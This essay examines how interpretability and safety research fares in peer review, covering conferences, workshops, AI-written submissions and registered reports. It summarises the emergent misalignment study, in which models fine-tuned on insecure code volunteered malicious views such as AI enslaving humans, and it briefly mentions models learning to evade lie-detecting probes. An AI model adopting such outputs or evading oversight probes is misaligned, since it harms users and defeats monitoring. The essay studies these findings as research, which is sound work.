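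Anthropic published its own study of the technique in 2023 on its Transformer Circuits website, where some articles carry comments from outside researchers. Trenton Bricken and colleagues don't seem to have explained publicly why they didn't publish it at a conference, so their choice isn't evidence that they expected unfair reviews, let alone that a conference rejected the study.

Sharkey and colleagues cite both studies, so a conference's approval doesn't seem to have been essential for an audience of specialists. It probably matters more to a student looking for a job, or to a team without a well-known company behind it.

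Kantamneni and colleagues later found that sparse autoencoders added little to ordinary probes, which is a good reason not to treat acceptance and later fame as proof that a tool works. The ICLR reviewers didn't necessarily make a mistake, though, because the original paper's claim was mostly about whether people could interpret the features.

### Emergent misalignment: an oral at ICML and an argument at *Nature*

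*Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a safety phenomenon report, has the most detailed public record. Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answered requests for code with insecure code and didn't mention the security holes. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. The same code didn't have this effect when the requests explained that the user wanted insecure code for a harmless purpose, such as a class.

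ICML gave the paper a spotlight and an oral presentation in July 2025, although the paper neither fully explained the phenomenon nor offered a defence against it.

A later version, *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, by Betley, Warncke and colleagues, appeared in *Nature* in January 2026. The journal published the referees' reports and the authors' replies in a file under the manuscript's earlier title, *Training LLMs on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*.

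Referee 1 found it very surprising that insecure code could lead to hatred of humans, and thought the harmless-purpose experiment was striking. The referee mainly complained that the paper didn't explain its importance well, but recommended acceptance after one round of revision.

Referee 2 called the observations "original, but of questionable significance". The referee argued that few people would deliberately train a product on insecure code, and that the paper didn't show whether the effect was a basic property of language models or a quirk of this dataset. The referee wanted experiments in other domains, an explanation, a less dramatic name, and defences. Bowers says reviewers asked his group for very similar things, but this referee was reviewing for a journal, and a machine learning conference had already singled out the paper for praise.

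The authors accepted some of the objections and resisted others:

| Objection | What the authors did |
|---|---|
| Results appear without the hypotheses behind them (Referee 1) | Reorganised the results around the questions they test |
| "Safety" is too broad a word for what other attacks damage (Referee 1) | Rewrote the introduction to separate misuse from misalignment |
| An experiment that trained models on sinister numbers, such as 666, lacks controls (Referee 2) | Ran two controls with ordinary numbers, and found no misalignment |
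| There are no results with less random sampling of answers (Referee 2) | Ran them, and found that the effect persisted |
| Too few domains (Referee 2) | Cited other teams' experiments |
| No defences (Referee 2) | Added a paragraph on other teams' defences |
| "Emergent" is misleading (Referee 2) | Kept the word and defended it in a supplement |

The first four changes clearly improved the paper. Two came from the hostile referee. The number controls are especially valuable because without them, readers couldn't rule out that training on any list of numbers would have the same effect. The request for a defence helped the central claim least, because whether a model turns malicious after this training doesn't depend on whether anyone can stop it.

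Referee 2 was also right to worry about the size of the effect. In the original experiments, every model except GPT-4o gave misaligned answers about 3% of the time or less on questions the authors had fixed in advance. A commenter on the forum post for *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, a follow-up study, similarly noted that the study found a rate of only 6% when it repeated the original experiment on an open model. The commenter argued that the more dramatic headline results depended on hand-picked tests.

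The authors replied to the referee that the exact rate wasn't very important because it varied with the model and the question. They said they only needed to show that the effect existed. That is a fair defence of a phenomenon report, though a reader deciding how much to worry needs to know the rate. The authors could also cite follow-up experiments with bad medical or financial advice, some of which produced misaligned answers about 40% of the time.

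In the second round, Referee 2 mainly questioned the paper's novelty. Earlier research had found that a single direction in a model's internal signals controls whether it refuses requests, so the referee didn't find it surprising that narrow training could remove refusals everywhere. The authors answered that their models did more than fail to refuse. The models volunteered harm to users who hadn't asked for it, whereas a "jailbroken" model helps users who ask for something harmful. The authors had already compared the two kinds of model and found that they behaved differently.

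The authors' argument is stronger here. The referee treated two different phenomena as one, which is an easy mistake for someone who knows the neighbouring literature but not this part of it. A "not novel" objection can sound well supported, with a specific citation, and still be wrong. The referee's other comparison, with models that learn the wrong goal from their training, was harder to dismiss, and the authors had told Referee 1 that the exact relationship was "very unclear".

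Referee 2 still had "substantial reservations" and listed four conditions for changing their mind, including a rigorous explanation and defences. The authors met them only in part. The file contains no further report from either referee, so the editors apparently published the paper without convincing Referee 2. An editor had also told the authors that they could cite the experiments in other domains instead of repeating them. Defenders of conferences hope a good area chair will handle unnecessary demands in the same way.

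But few phenomenon reports could have supported such a reply to Referee 2. The preprint had been public for months, and other teams, including some at leading AI companies, had already tested new domains, looked for the cause and tried out defences. The authors pointed to this work and to the paper's 72 citations, and Referee 1 also took the follow-up work as a sign of significance. An equally sound report that nobody had noticed would have faced the same objections without this evidence.

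### Activation steering: overtaken on the benchmarks

Activation steering changes a model's behaviour by altering its internal signals while it runs. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Activation Addition*, described an unusually cheap way to do this:

1. Run the model on two contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", and record its internal signals at one layer.
2. Subtract the second set of signals from the first.
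3. Multiply the difference by a chosen strength, and add it to the model's signals while it responds to a user.

With this difference added, a model completing the sentence "I hate you because..." wrote something affectionate. The method needs no further training and can work with a single pair of prompts.

Turner and colleagues first published the work as a forum post, where readers argued about whether it explained clearly enough how it related to earlier research. The version submitted to ICLR 2025 had a new title, newer models and a detailed comparison with related methods. Its claims were also weaker. Turner and colleagues had written in an earlier abstract that the method gave control "without damaging the model's performance". In the ICLR abstract, they wrote that it only "sometimes" preserved performance on other tasks, and that it didn't achieve the state of the art.

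The benchmark results explain the caution. On one set of prompts, the method reduced toxic output by 20%, while the best competing method reduced it by 29%. On text from an abusive message board, the figures were 6% and 37%, and the steered text was also much less fluent. According to the paper, the method had initially seemed the best at reducing toxicity, but stronger ones had since come out. Steering a model towards a topic worked much better. With the right settings, the model talked about weddings more than 90% of the time, compared with about 2% without steering.

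A co-author's website still lists the paper as a preprint. That doesn't establish that ICLR rejected it, since authors can also withdraw.

This history partly fits the claim that conferences push authors to present observations as methods. Perhaps the paper's most interesting finding is that the technique works at all. Nobody trained the model to handle signals from another prompt, yet it usually keeps writing sensible text. The paper describes this as surprising and treats it as evidence about how models represent concepts. But a reader who looks mainly at the toxicity results will see a method that performs worse than the alternatives.

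But it was promoted as a method from the start. *ActAdd*, the forum summary, calls it an "alignment method" and stresses what it doesn't need. That claim made it reasonable to ask how well the method worked, and the tests exposed a loss of fluency that users needed to know about. The delay also hurt more than it would have for a finding about how models work, because better steering methods appeared in the meantime.

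*Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Rimsky, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024), which Turner co-authored, developed a related technique based on the same idea. It won an Outstanding Paper Award at ACL.

### Two tools, only one with a conference paper

NNsight is a software package for examining and altering a model's internal signals. It works with NDIF, a service that runs very large models for researchers who don't have the hardware. The July 2024 preprint's abstract simply describes the two systems and the problem they address.

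*NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2025), the version that ICLR accepted, makes more of an argument. Its later abstract describes a survey of the machine learning literature that found a growing gap in research on the internals of the largest models. The abstract also describes using the software to apply a range of research methods to huge models, and comparing the software's performance with that of earlier approaches.

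These additions help reviewers judge whether anyone needs the tool and whether it is better than what exists, which are the two hardest things to judge in a tool paper. A reviewer can check a survey and a speed test without waiting to see who adopts the software. The authors may have added them because reviewers asked or because they expected reviewers to ask. Either way, the additions give a prospective user more reason to try the tool, so this kind of pressure is better than a demand for an irrelevant fix.

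TransformerLens, an interpretability library that Neel Nanda created, doesn't seem to have a conference paper of its own. Its reputation comes from the research people have done with it. The library's gallery lists some of that research, including the grokking paper.

The library's success shows that a tool can spread without a conference's approval, but not how reviewers would have treated a paper about it. Nanda was also unusually well placed to promote the library, having used it in research that attracted a lot of attention. The current maintainers, Bryce Meyer and Jonah Larson, can't count other people's papers as their own publications, which could be a strong reason for someone on an academic career path to write a conference paper about the library.

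### Why famous cases are a poor test

These histories disprove the strongest version of the complaint, because ICLR and ICML have accepted phenomenon reports about toy models, reports without a fix, and at least one tool paper, and have featured some of them prominently. But famous papers would probably look well treated even if reviewers were biased, because acceptance can help make a paper famous.

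Suppose, with invented numbers, that researchers submit 1,000 equally good phenomenon reports and a conference accepts 300. One in ten of the accepted papers becomes famous, but only one in a hundred of the rejected ones does. That makes 30 famous accepted papers and 7 famous rejected ones. Anyone who looked only at the famous papers would find an acceptance rate of 81%, when the rate for all the reports was 30%.

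Now suppose that a bias against these papers cuts the number accepted to 150. Of the famous papers, 15 would be accepted and about 8 rejected, an acceptance rate of 64%. In a sample of eight famous papers, the expected number of acceptances would fall from about six and a half to about five. The list above is too short to show even this very large bias.

Lists of famous papers that conferences once rejected have the same problem. Those papers became well known despite being rejected, often because their authors were persistent or already had an audience. They show that reviewers make mistakes, but both kinds of list leave out the papers that stayed obscure because they were rejected.

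A fairer sample would start with submissions, before anyone knows which will become famous. Rigg's list of ICLR 2025 submissions gives some idea of how such a sample would differ. Of roughly the first 90 interpretability papers on it, a little more than half had a mean reviewer score below 5. Five papers that Rigg rated above 2 out of 3 for excitement got mixed reviews, with mean scores of 7.8, 7.25, 6.75, 4.75 and 3.5.

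Five papers and one reader's taste can't show whether the reviewers or Rigg judged better. But someone could repeat the comparison on a larger scale by asking several interpretability researchers to rate a random set of new submissions without seeing the reviews. A few years later, they could check which papers others had built on, and whether the conference had rejected a larger share of the useful phenomenon reports than of the equally useful method papers. They would have to allow for the attention that acceptance brings, perhaps by comparing papers that scored just above and just below the borderline.

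## Workshops as an outlet for early and unusual work

Three of the eight well-known works described above appeared at a workshop before ICLR or ICML accepted them. A workshop is a small meeting on one subject, usually a day long, held alongside a conference. Most are non-archival, so an accepted paper doesn't count as a formal publication and its authors can still submit it to a conference. This makes workshops a good place to first present a strange result or a half-finished tool.

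### How workshop review differs

The main example in interpretability is the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop, which began at ICML in 2024. Authors could submit four or eight pages. Reviewers judged originality, technical strength and relevance without knowing who the authors were, and they didn't have to read appendices.

Novelty was still a criterion, but the organisers invited several kinds of work that can be hard to publish elsewhere. These included exploratory, qualitative analysis of what happens inside a network, rigorous negative results, datasets, tutorials, and software such as TransformerLens and NNsight.

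When someone asked on a forum whether a tool for inspecting networks would be suitable for a workshop, an organiser said it looked relevant but that the paper should explain why interpretability researchers would need it. The organiser suggested making those researchers want to use the tool, for example by showing that it made a hard task easy. A specialist can judge whether it does much more easily than a reviewer who has never tried to record a model's internal signals.

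For its second edition, in 2025, the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop looked for reviewers among people who had written papers in the field. This addresses Farquhar's complaint that alignment researchers get few expert reviews, but specialists can share blind spots. The workshop's first prize in 2024 went to the paper on the geometry of concepts, and critics later used random numbers to reproduce the paper's shapes.

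Workshops also tend to accept less complete work. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (2026) states that the BabyLM workshop, which runs a competition in training language models, will reject competition papers only for unjustified claims, serious technical problems, missing detail or minimal effort. The workshop's feedback is mostly meant to improve the papers. A conference would reject many papers that meet this standard.

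A workshop can accept most submissions and still review them carefully. *Generative AI for Education (GAIED)* (2024) describes a workshop that gave each submission at least three reviews and accepted 33 of 48 (69%).

### What authors gain and lose

The most obvious advantage of workshops is speed. *Mech Interp Workshop @ ICML 2026* (Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop, 2026) lists a submission deadline of 8 May and a decision date of 12 June, a wait of 35 days, compared with 141 days at NeurIPS this year.

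The workshop's deadline was two days after the NeurIPS deadline, and the organisers welcomed papers under review at NeurIPS. A team could submit the same paper to both in one week, discuss it with specialists in Seoul in July, and get the NeurIPS decision in September. The team couldn't revise the NeurIPS submission in between, but could use the comments in the paper's next version. Submitting to both adds reviewing work, since two sets of people read the same paper.

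Authors may learn more from people who stop at their poster than from the written reviews. Lee and Arcuschin Moreno say in *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability* that the workshop's 2025 edition attracted more than 600 people.

Workshop papers earn less career credit than main-conference papers, which is their main drawback. When MCML (2026), a German machine learning research centre, announced 88 papers at ICML, it separated them into 72 main-conference papers and 16 workshop papers. Workshop papers still earn some credit; MATS, for example, lists acceptance at NeurIPS workshops among the notable outputs of its summer 2024 trainees. But the hiring effect that Miserocchi and colleagues estimated was for acceptance to ICLR's main conference, and employers have less reason to be impressed by a workshop that accepts most submissions.

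Some workshops publish proceedings. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) appeared in a volume from the Association for Computational Linguistics, like other papers from that long-running interpretability workshop. Authors get a citable publication, but they usually can't submit the same paper to a conference afterward. BabyLM lets authors choose whether their paper goes in the proceedings. This seems sensible, because a student with a small finished study may want the publication, while a team with an early draft may want to submit to a conference later.

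### From 143 submissions to 801

The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop received 143 submissions in 2024, 320 in 2025 and 801 in 2026. It accepted 93 (65%) of the 2024 submissions.

By 2026 the workshop had room for only about 200 in-person posters. The organisers didn't want to reject good papers for lack of space, so they accepted the others that met their standard as virtual posters. The in-person places alone equal about 25% of all submissions, including desk-rejected ones, so the overall acceptance rate was higher, by an amount that depends on the number of virtual posters. At the 2024 acceptance rate, the workshop would have accepted about 520 papers.

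Virtual posters let a conference accept work it has no room for, instead of rejecting it in a way that looks like a judgement about quality. Some authors suspected that NeurIPS made such rejections in 2025. However, an author with a virtual poster can list it on a CV but misses most of the conversation, which probably matters more for early work.

The 2026 rate also wouldn't be comparable with the 2024 rate. The first edition excluded papers that a conference or journal had already accepted, while the 2026 edition welcomed papers from ICML's main programme, so the papers accepted in 2026 could include both rough drafts and work that had already passed a full conference review.

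Single-author papers accounted for more than a quarter of the growth in submissions between 2024 and 2026. They rose from roughly 13 papers (about 9% of submissions) to roughly 200 (24%). One person was first author of six papers in 2026.

### Machine-written papers and reviews

The organisers suspected that language models had written many of the new papers. Even as specialists in the field, they often read an abstract three times without understanding what it claimed.

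Before review began, the organisers used software to look for abstracts that seemed machine-written and references that don't exist. An organiser then checked every flagged paper. The organisers desk-rejected 59 of the 801 submissions, and only for an incomprehensible abstract or blatantly invented references.

They also ran every submission and review through Pangram, a commercial detector of machine-written text. They copied the method from NeurIPS's position paper track:

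1. Split the text into chunks.
2. Have Pangram estimate the probability that each chunk is machine-written, and flag the chunk if the figure is above 0.75.
3. Score the text by the percentage of its chunks that are flagged.

When they compared groups, they counted a paper as machine-written if at least 75% of its chunks were, and a review only if all of its chunks were. They left out the ambiguous cases.

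The organisers' spotlight papers were mostly human-written, and more than 90% of them had under a quarter of their chunks flagged as AI-written. Rejected and desk-rejected papers had the highest detector scores. The result for desk-rejected papers is partly circular, because the organisers had used the same detector to decide which abstracts to check. The result for rejected papers is more informative, but reviewers may have marked some of them down for sounding like a chatbot rather than for bad research.

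Reviews changed too. Almost all of them read as human-written in 2024, but by 2026 half had at least one passage flagged as AI-written and 17% were flagged throughout. This matters because workshops mainly offer expert attention, and authors can get a chatbot's opinion without submitting to one.

Machine-written reviews also gave machine-written papers higher scores, with an average recommendation of 3.82, compared with 3.08 from human reviewers. When the organisers compared only the 24 machine-written papers that had at least one review of each kind, the machine-written reviews' scores were 1.38 points higher on average.

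Chance alone probably doesn't explain a gap that large. Assuming the gap varied from paper to paper with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the margin of error for 24 papers would be about 0.6 points. The bigger problem is that reviewers chose whether to use a language model. Those who did may have been less expert or more rushed, and might have been just as generous without it. The 24 papers were also an unusual group, with a gap almost twice as large as in the wider comparison.

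*ICML 2026 Tightens Rules After LLM Policy Fails* (Voss, 2026) reports on a much larger study, of ICML's policies on reviewers' use of language models, in which scores differed by only 0.002 points across 24,661 submissions. The two results could both be right. The ICML study averaged over all kinds of paper, and many reviewers may have ignored the rules, whereas the workshop's result is about machine-written reviews of machine-written papers.

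### How far to trust the detector

NeurIPS (2026) tested Pangram, a detector of AI-generated text, before using it to help desk-reject 178 position papers, 18.4% of that track's submissions. To check for false positives, the track chairs ran it on 159 papers from a 2022 conference, all written before ChatGPT's release. It flagged less than half of the text in each one. It also didn't flag passages that a language model had proofread or lightly copyedited, though the chairs tested only 10.

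The share of position papers flagged from beginning to end depends heavily on chunk length. It was 28.2% with Pangram's usual chunks of 250 to 350 words, and 2.2% with chunks of about 100 words. A long chunk can be flagged even if a person wrote part of it, but a short one gives the detector less text to assess. In a test on 10 papers written by ChatGPT, the detector flagged every long chunk but only 91% of medium-length ones.

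The workshop's 17% figure is therefore much less exact than it looks. A typical review has only a few chunks, so "flagged throughout" might mean three out of three. Pangram also supplied the computing credits for the analysis, though the organisers did it themselves.

A detector for AI-generated text measures style. It can't show whether an experiment was real or whether a person checked the result, and a careful researcher who writes poor English may have good reasons to let a model do the writing. The organisers accept that AI-assisted research will continue and that some AI-generated results are worth reading. They want authors to know what is in their papers and be able to defend it.

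To encourage this, they suggest publishing every submission with its author names, even if it is rejected, as ICLR does. They also mention limiting submissions per author, which one journal has done. Publishing rejected papers would probably deter people who submit several papers they haven't read. It might also deter students with odd results they can't explain, and workshops are partly meant for those students.

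Another approach is to check the research instead of the prose. *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tan, 2025) demonstrates an unfinished system for evaluating interpretability research done by AI agents. It checks whether the agent followed its plan, whether the experiments give the same results when rerun, and whether the findings generalise. Interpretability suits this kind of checking because the experiments run entirely on computers. If the system works, reviewers could spend their time judging whether a finding matters, where their opinions are most useful.

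### Safety workshops with other aims

The ML Safety Workshop at NeurIPS 2022 covered a wider range of subjects, including resistance to attacks, alignment, and the discovery of unexpected behaviour in models. Its organisers believed it was the first workshop at a top machine learning conference to emphasise existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future. They offered $100,000 in prizes, compared with $1,750 at the first Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop. Half of the $100,000 was for the best papers and half for good explanations of how the work related to existential risk.

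The prizes for explaining existential risk gave safety researchers credit for an argument that ordinary reviewers might have called irrelevant. They also gave everyone else a reason to add a few paragraphs about existential risk just to win money, much as an author might add a training fix just to please a conference reviewer. The organisers tried to prevent this by requiring authors to engage with existing arguments.

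FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, runs Alignment Workshops that are mainly for talks and discussion. *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026) describes a one-day event attended by nearly 200 people from AI companies, universities, governments and safety groups, held as ICML was starting in the same city. Chris Cundy presented work on how models learn to evade lie-detecting probes, which had already earned an honourable mention at ICML. Atticus Geiger described where research on the geometry of models' internal signals was heading and said it had not got there yet.

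A talk like Geiger's could influence the field more than many published papers. But talks can't replace review, because getting a speaking slot usually depends on who already knows the speaker's work. An unknown researcher with a surprising result is better off submitting to an open call for papers.

### Workshops depend on spare rooms

Each workshop has to win its place again every year, and the host conferences turn most proposals down.

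| Conference in 2026 | Workshop proposals | Accepted | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR | 135 | 40 | 29.6% |
| ICML | 247 | 44 | 17.8% |
| NeurIPS | 454 | 102 | 22.5% |

(These figures leave out invalid proposals at ICLR and NeurIPS, and desk-rejected and withdrawn ones at ICML.)

ICLR set its number of workshops by the number of rooms available in Rio de Janeiro. NeurIPS (2026) is holding its workshops in Sydney, Paris and Atlanta, and attributes the cities' different acceptance rates to the number of proposals and rooms for each. It also tried to balance research areas, so proposals in popular areas faced more competition.

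The ICML chairs, Neu and Paquette (2026), say in *Announcing the ICML 2026 Workshops and Affinity Workshops* that they narrowed the field to about 70 proposals, all of which they were confident would have made great workshops, and then had to cut about 26 of them. They made every decision themselves and admit that personal taste played a part. Where a workshop had run before, they sometimes had to choose between its organisers and a new group proposing the same topic.

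The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop survived that cut. It could easily be rejected in another year without any decline in its quality, and hundreds of authors would then need another venue. The Sydney programme alone includes other options, such as *Interpretability as a Science* and a workshop on interpreting the behaviour of AI agents. ICML also held a workshop this year on reproducible failures of agents, which would suit some phenomenon reports.

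### A conference for interpretability?

Interpretability research could stop depending on venues run by others if it had its own conference. The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop's organisers point out that if submissions doubled two more times, they would reach about 3,200, roughly as many as ICLR had in 2022.

A separate conference could give a good phenomenon report or software library a full publication reviewed by specialists, which a workshop can't. It could also write its own criteria. For instance, reviewers could check whether an effect is real and well measured without ever asking for a fix. Authors wouldn't have to persuade a reviewer who works on image generation that a tool for studying attention heads is useful.

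Interpretability already has a small independent meeting, the New England Mechanistic Interpretability workshop (NEMI), which is holding its third edition in Boston this year with invited speakers, selected talks and posters. It shows that interpretability researchers will travel to an event that isn't attached to a big conference. It is unclear whether employers would value a publication from such an event, and a new conference would probably need years to earn the prestige that makes ICLR acceptance worth having.

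Isolation is the more serious risk, because nobody at a conference only for interpretability would have to explain how to interest other fields in the work. *Is Interpretability for Control or for Science*, an attendee's account of another interpretability workshop at ICML 2025, reports that someone asked the panel how to do this, given that outsiders often don't find interpretability very useful. One panellist replied, not very seriously, that there was no need to convince anyone to join.

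Mechanistic interpretability researchers have already duplicated natural language processing work they hadn't read, and a meeting where everyone has read the same papers would make such duplication more likely. The first Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop was partly an attempt to bring together separate groups in industry and academia. Its organisers wrote in *Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop Happening at ICML 2024* that they saw a place at ICML as a sign of growing legitimacy.

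A new conference wouldn't solve the shortage of reviewers either. The same specialists would have to review for it, probably on top of their work for NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. Anyone can also send a machine-written paper to a small conference as easily as to a large one.

Language-processing researchers created an interpretability track at ACL, which is less drastic than starting a separate conference. A track can have its own specialist reviewers and chairs, its papers still count as publications at a well-known conference, and people from other fields can come across the posters. At ACL in 2023, interpretability papers did at least as well as others. NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR could try the same thing without much difficulty, along with a non-archival workshop for work that isn't ready. The case for a separate conference would be much stronger if they tried this and well-supported reports of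 phenomena and tool papers still did worse than method papers.

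## Registered reports: review before the results are known

A registered report is a paper that a journal accepts based on its question and planned method, before anyone knows the results. Workshop and conference reviewers, by contrast, judge a study after they know its results. The format's main purpose is to prevent publication bias, which arises when journals prefer results that support a hypothesis and researchers leave other results unpublished.

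### The two stages

*The past, present, and future of Registered Reports* (Chambers and Tzavella, 2022) describes how the format works. At Stage 1, authors submit their question, hypotheses, method and analysis plan, along with any pilot data. Reviewers can ask for changes to the design before the study is run. If the journal approves the plan, it gives in-principle acceptance, a promise to publish the paper whatever the result, as long as the authors follow the plan and interpret the results fairly. The authors then usually deposit the plan in a registry and run the study.

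At Stage 2, researchers submit the full paper. Reviewers check that the researchers followed the plan, explained any deviations and drew conclusions that fit the evidence. An editor can't reject the paper because of its result, or because a reviewer has found a new flaw in the approved method. The journal can still reject a study that fails quality checks written into the plan, but this is rare. The three journals where Chambers edited registered reports had not rejected any at Stage 2.

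At Stage 1, *PLOS Biology* judges how important the question is, while *Cortex*, one of the first journals to offer the format, judges only whether it is scientifically valid. A reviewer who thinks a phenomenon isn't worth studying unless the paper also fixes it could therefore still block the plan at a journal like *PLOS Biology*.

### Preregistration without review

In ordinary preregistration, researchers record their hypotheses and analysis plan in a time-stamped document before they start. Nobody has to approve the plan, and no journal promises to publish the results. *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (2023) points out that this requires only a third party willing to time-stamp the document, so it works even when reviewers are scarce. Preregistration makes it harder for researchers to rewrite a hypothesis to fit the data, but a journal can still reject the finished paper because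 its result is negative.

The evidence that preregistration alone reduces bias is weak. Pick, Takola and colleagues, in *Pre-registration and Registered Reports in Ecology and Evolutionary Biology*, found only one study that had looked at preregistration separately from registered reports. In that study, the share of positive results differed by one percentage point between preregistered and other papers.

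One reason may be that researchers often depart from their plans. The Transmitter's *Null and Noteworthy* describes an analysis of 92 published brain-recording papers, of which only 15 had fully followed their registered plans. Some of the 92 were registered reports, so the figure can't show how much Stage 2 review helps.

### Evidence from other sciences

Registered reports contain far more negative results than ordinary papers. Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared 71 registered reports in psychology with a random sample of 152 ordinary papers that tested hypotheses. The first hypothesis was supported in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports.

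Less publication bias is a plausible explanation for the gap, but authors with a guaranteed publication may also test riskier ideas, and many registered reports are replications of doubtful findings. Replications can't easily explain the whole gap, though. According to Chambers and Tzavella, about half of the hypotheses in published registered reports come from original studies. If the other half came from replications that all failed, and the original studies succeeded at the usual rate of 96%, the overall success rate would still be 48%.

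Registered reports also seem better than other papers. The Center for Open Science's *Initial evidence that Registered Reports are associated with greater research rigor* (2021) describes a study by Courtney Soderberg and colleagues, in which 353 researchers rated 29 registered reports and 57 comparison papers. Half the comparison papers had the same lead authors as the registered reports, and the rest were on similar topics in the same journals. The researchers rated each paper's question and method before reading its results.

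Registered reports had higher average ratings on all 19 criteria. The differences were large for the rigour of the method and analysis, and small enough to be due to chance for the novelty of the question. So the format doesn't seem to make papers dull, which is a common worry. But studies weren't randomly assigned to the format, and careful researchers may be more likely to choose it.

Chambers and Tzavella also report that other researchers could reproduce the published numbers in 57% of 35 registered reports that shared their data and code, compared with 31% in an earlier analysis of ordinary articles. Chambers helped found the format and the Center for Open Science promotes it, so independent evidence would be welcome. SIPS's *Characterizing Research on the Uptake, Impacts, and Process of Registered Reports* (June 2026), a review of the research in psychology, still called the evidence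 limited. Several journals are now taking part in randomised trials of a narrower version, which the Center for Open Science describes in *The Registered Revisions Project*.

### The NeurIPS trials

Machine learning researchers have tried the format three times. The first trial was at a computer vision conference in 2019, and VisionBib's *Journals starting with prer* lists seven studies from it. Larger trials followed at NeurIPS workshops in 2020 and 2021. The organisers called the format "pre-registration", but they reviewed and accepted papers before the experiments, so the papers were registered reports.

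*Pre-registration in a nutshell*, the organisers' page for the 2021 workshop, sets out the process:

1. By 19 September, authors submitted a proposal of up to five pages, with no experimental results.
2. Reviewers had about a week, and authors then had a week to reply.
3. Decisions came on 22 October, 33 days after the deadline, and authors presented their proposals in December.
4. Authors had until 7 May 2022 to submit a full paper for a published volume.

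In the last step, reviewers checked whether the authors had made a good-faith attempt to complete the planned experiments, which is a looser test than journals use at Stage 2.

The 2020 workshop led to 23 completed papers, which Bertinetto, Henriques and colleagues (2020) collected in *NeurIPS 2020 Workshop on Pre-registration in Machine Learning*. In 2021 the organisers accepted ten proposals, probably from about 30 submissions, since the accepted proposals' ID numbers run up to 29. At least three of the ten led to completed papers, according to dblp's *2nd Pre-Registration Workshop @ NeurIPS 2021* (2021).

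Albanie, Henriques and colleagues wrote *The pre-registration workshop* to introduce the 2021 workshop. They called the 2020 trial successful and said that people had asked them to repeat it, but popularity with participants is weak evidence that the research improved. No later edition seems to have followed.

The trials also provide little evidence about phenomenon reports. Judging by their titles, most of the 2020 papers were on ordinary machine learning subjects such as video generation and object tracking, and many proposed a method. One 2021 proposal was closer to interpretability because it was about evaluating methods that identify which inputs a model relies on.

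### Uses since 2025

Nobody seems to have published a registered report in interpretability or AI safety since 2025. *Reproducibility* (2025) argued for compulsory preregistration in AI research and noted that the field's venues didn't require it.

Some researchers preregister anyway. *Pre-registered tests of solid-state-physics-inspired LLM compression* (2026) put its plans in a public repository before running each pilot, and reported a negative result. *Aegix Pulse* (2026), about a system that generates personalised content, fixed its test data and scoring rules in advance, limited how many times the system could be modified, and recorded every failed attempt.

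*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026), published by ICML, makes the most detailed proposal. Vaccaro tested whether language models show anchoring, in which an irrelevant number pulls someone's estimate towards it. Varying details such as the model family, the system prompt and the treatment of outliers gave 2,430 versions of the experiment. Some showed strong anchoring, some showed none, and others showed the reverse. A researcher could pick three models that happened to agree and present them as proof that the effect is general.

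Researchers who use Vaccaro's template record the exact model versions, the full text of every prompt, and how they will treat refusals. They must also disclose how many prompts and models they tried during the pilot.

### A plan for testing one component

Suppose a team notices that language models often abandon a correct answer when the user objects. In a pilot on one open model, disabling a single attention head made this happen less often. The team now wants to test whether one head has a large effect on this behaviour in other models. The details below are invented.

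| Part of the plan | Fixed in advance | Later choice that would be exploratory |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Exact versions of two open models the team hasn't tested | Adding a third model after a weak result |
| Component | The head whose output changes most when a user objects, found with 200 separate questions | Trying the runner-up, or disabling several heads |
| Prompts | 1,000 questions the model first answers correctly, and one exact wording of the objection | Using a politer objection, or reporting only the maths questions |
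| Intervention | Replace the head's output with its average on ordinary text, and do the same to a random head in the same layer for comparison | Replacing the output with zeros |
| Outcome | Share of correct answers abandoned, counting refusals as abandoned | Measuring the model's confidence, or leaving out refusals |
| Effect size | At least 10 percentage points fewer abandoned answers than with the random head | Deciding that 4 points is enough |
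| Failure condition | A reduction of less than 6 points in either model | Blaming the model that failed and dropping it |

The 6-point limit comes from the sample size. If the model abandons 40% of its answers with the random head disabled and 30% with the chosen one disabled, the margin of error for the difference is about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.4 \times 0.6}{1000} + \frac{0.3 \times 0.7}{1000}} \approx 0.042$$

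or 4 points. It is probably a little smaller, because both conditions use the same questions. An estimate below 6 points would therefore make a true effect of 10 points unlikely. Anything between 6 and 10 would be inconclusive.

The plan also needs quality checks. Each model must abandon at least 20% of its answers when nothing is disabled, because otherwise there is too little behaviour to explain. Disabling the head must not reduce accuracy on ordinary questions by more than 2 points, since a damaged model might behave differently for unrelated reasons.

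A Stage 1 reviewer who knows interpretability might point out that other heads sometimes compensate for a disabled one, so finding no effect from disabling the head wouldn't prove that it normally does nothing. The team could then add the reverse test, copying the head's signals from a run in which the user objected into one in which the user didn't. In ordinary review, the team would hear this criticism only after finishing the study.

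Suppose the reduction is 12 points in one model and 3 in the other. The team has to report that its general claim failed. If it then notices a reduction of 11 points on the second model's maths questions, it can report that as an exploratory result and test it later on new questions.

### Which papers would benefit

Registered reports suit replications and studies that check whether a known phenomenon occurs in new models. The invented team that failed to replicate a lie-detecting probe, for example, could have had its paper accepted before anyone knew whether the probe worked. The paper would not have needed a surprising result, which the Negative Results category at NeurIPS requires.

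Registered reports don't suit exploratory research, which is how many phenomenon reports begin. *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (Søgaard, Hershcovich and de Lhoneux, 2023) gives the example of a study of how a language model transfers knowledge between languages. The study found that transfer worked best between languages with similar structures. The researchers could hardly have known beforehand that structure would matter more than, say, shared ancestry.

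Søgaard and colleagues write their discussion as a dialogue. One character replies that exploratory work wouldn't have to be registered. The other worries that if registration helps papers get accepted, supervisors will steer students towards predictable hypotheses. That would be bad for safety research, which depends on people noticing things nobody predicted.

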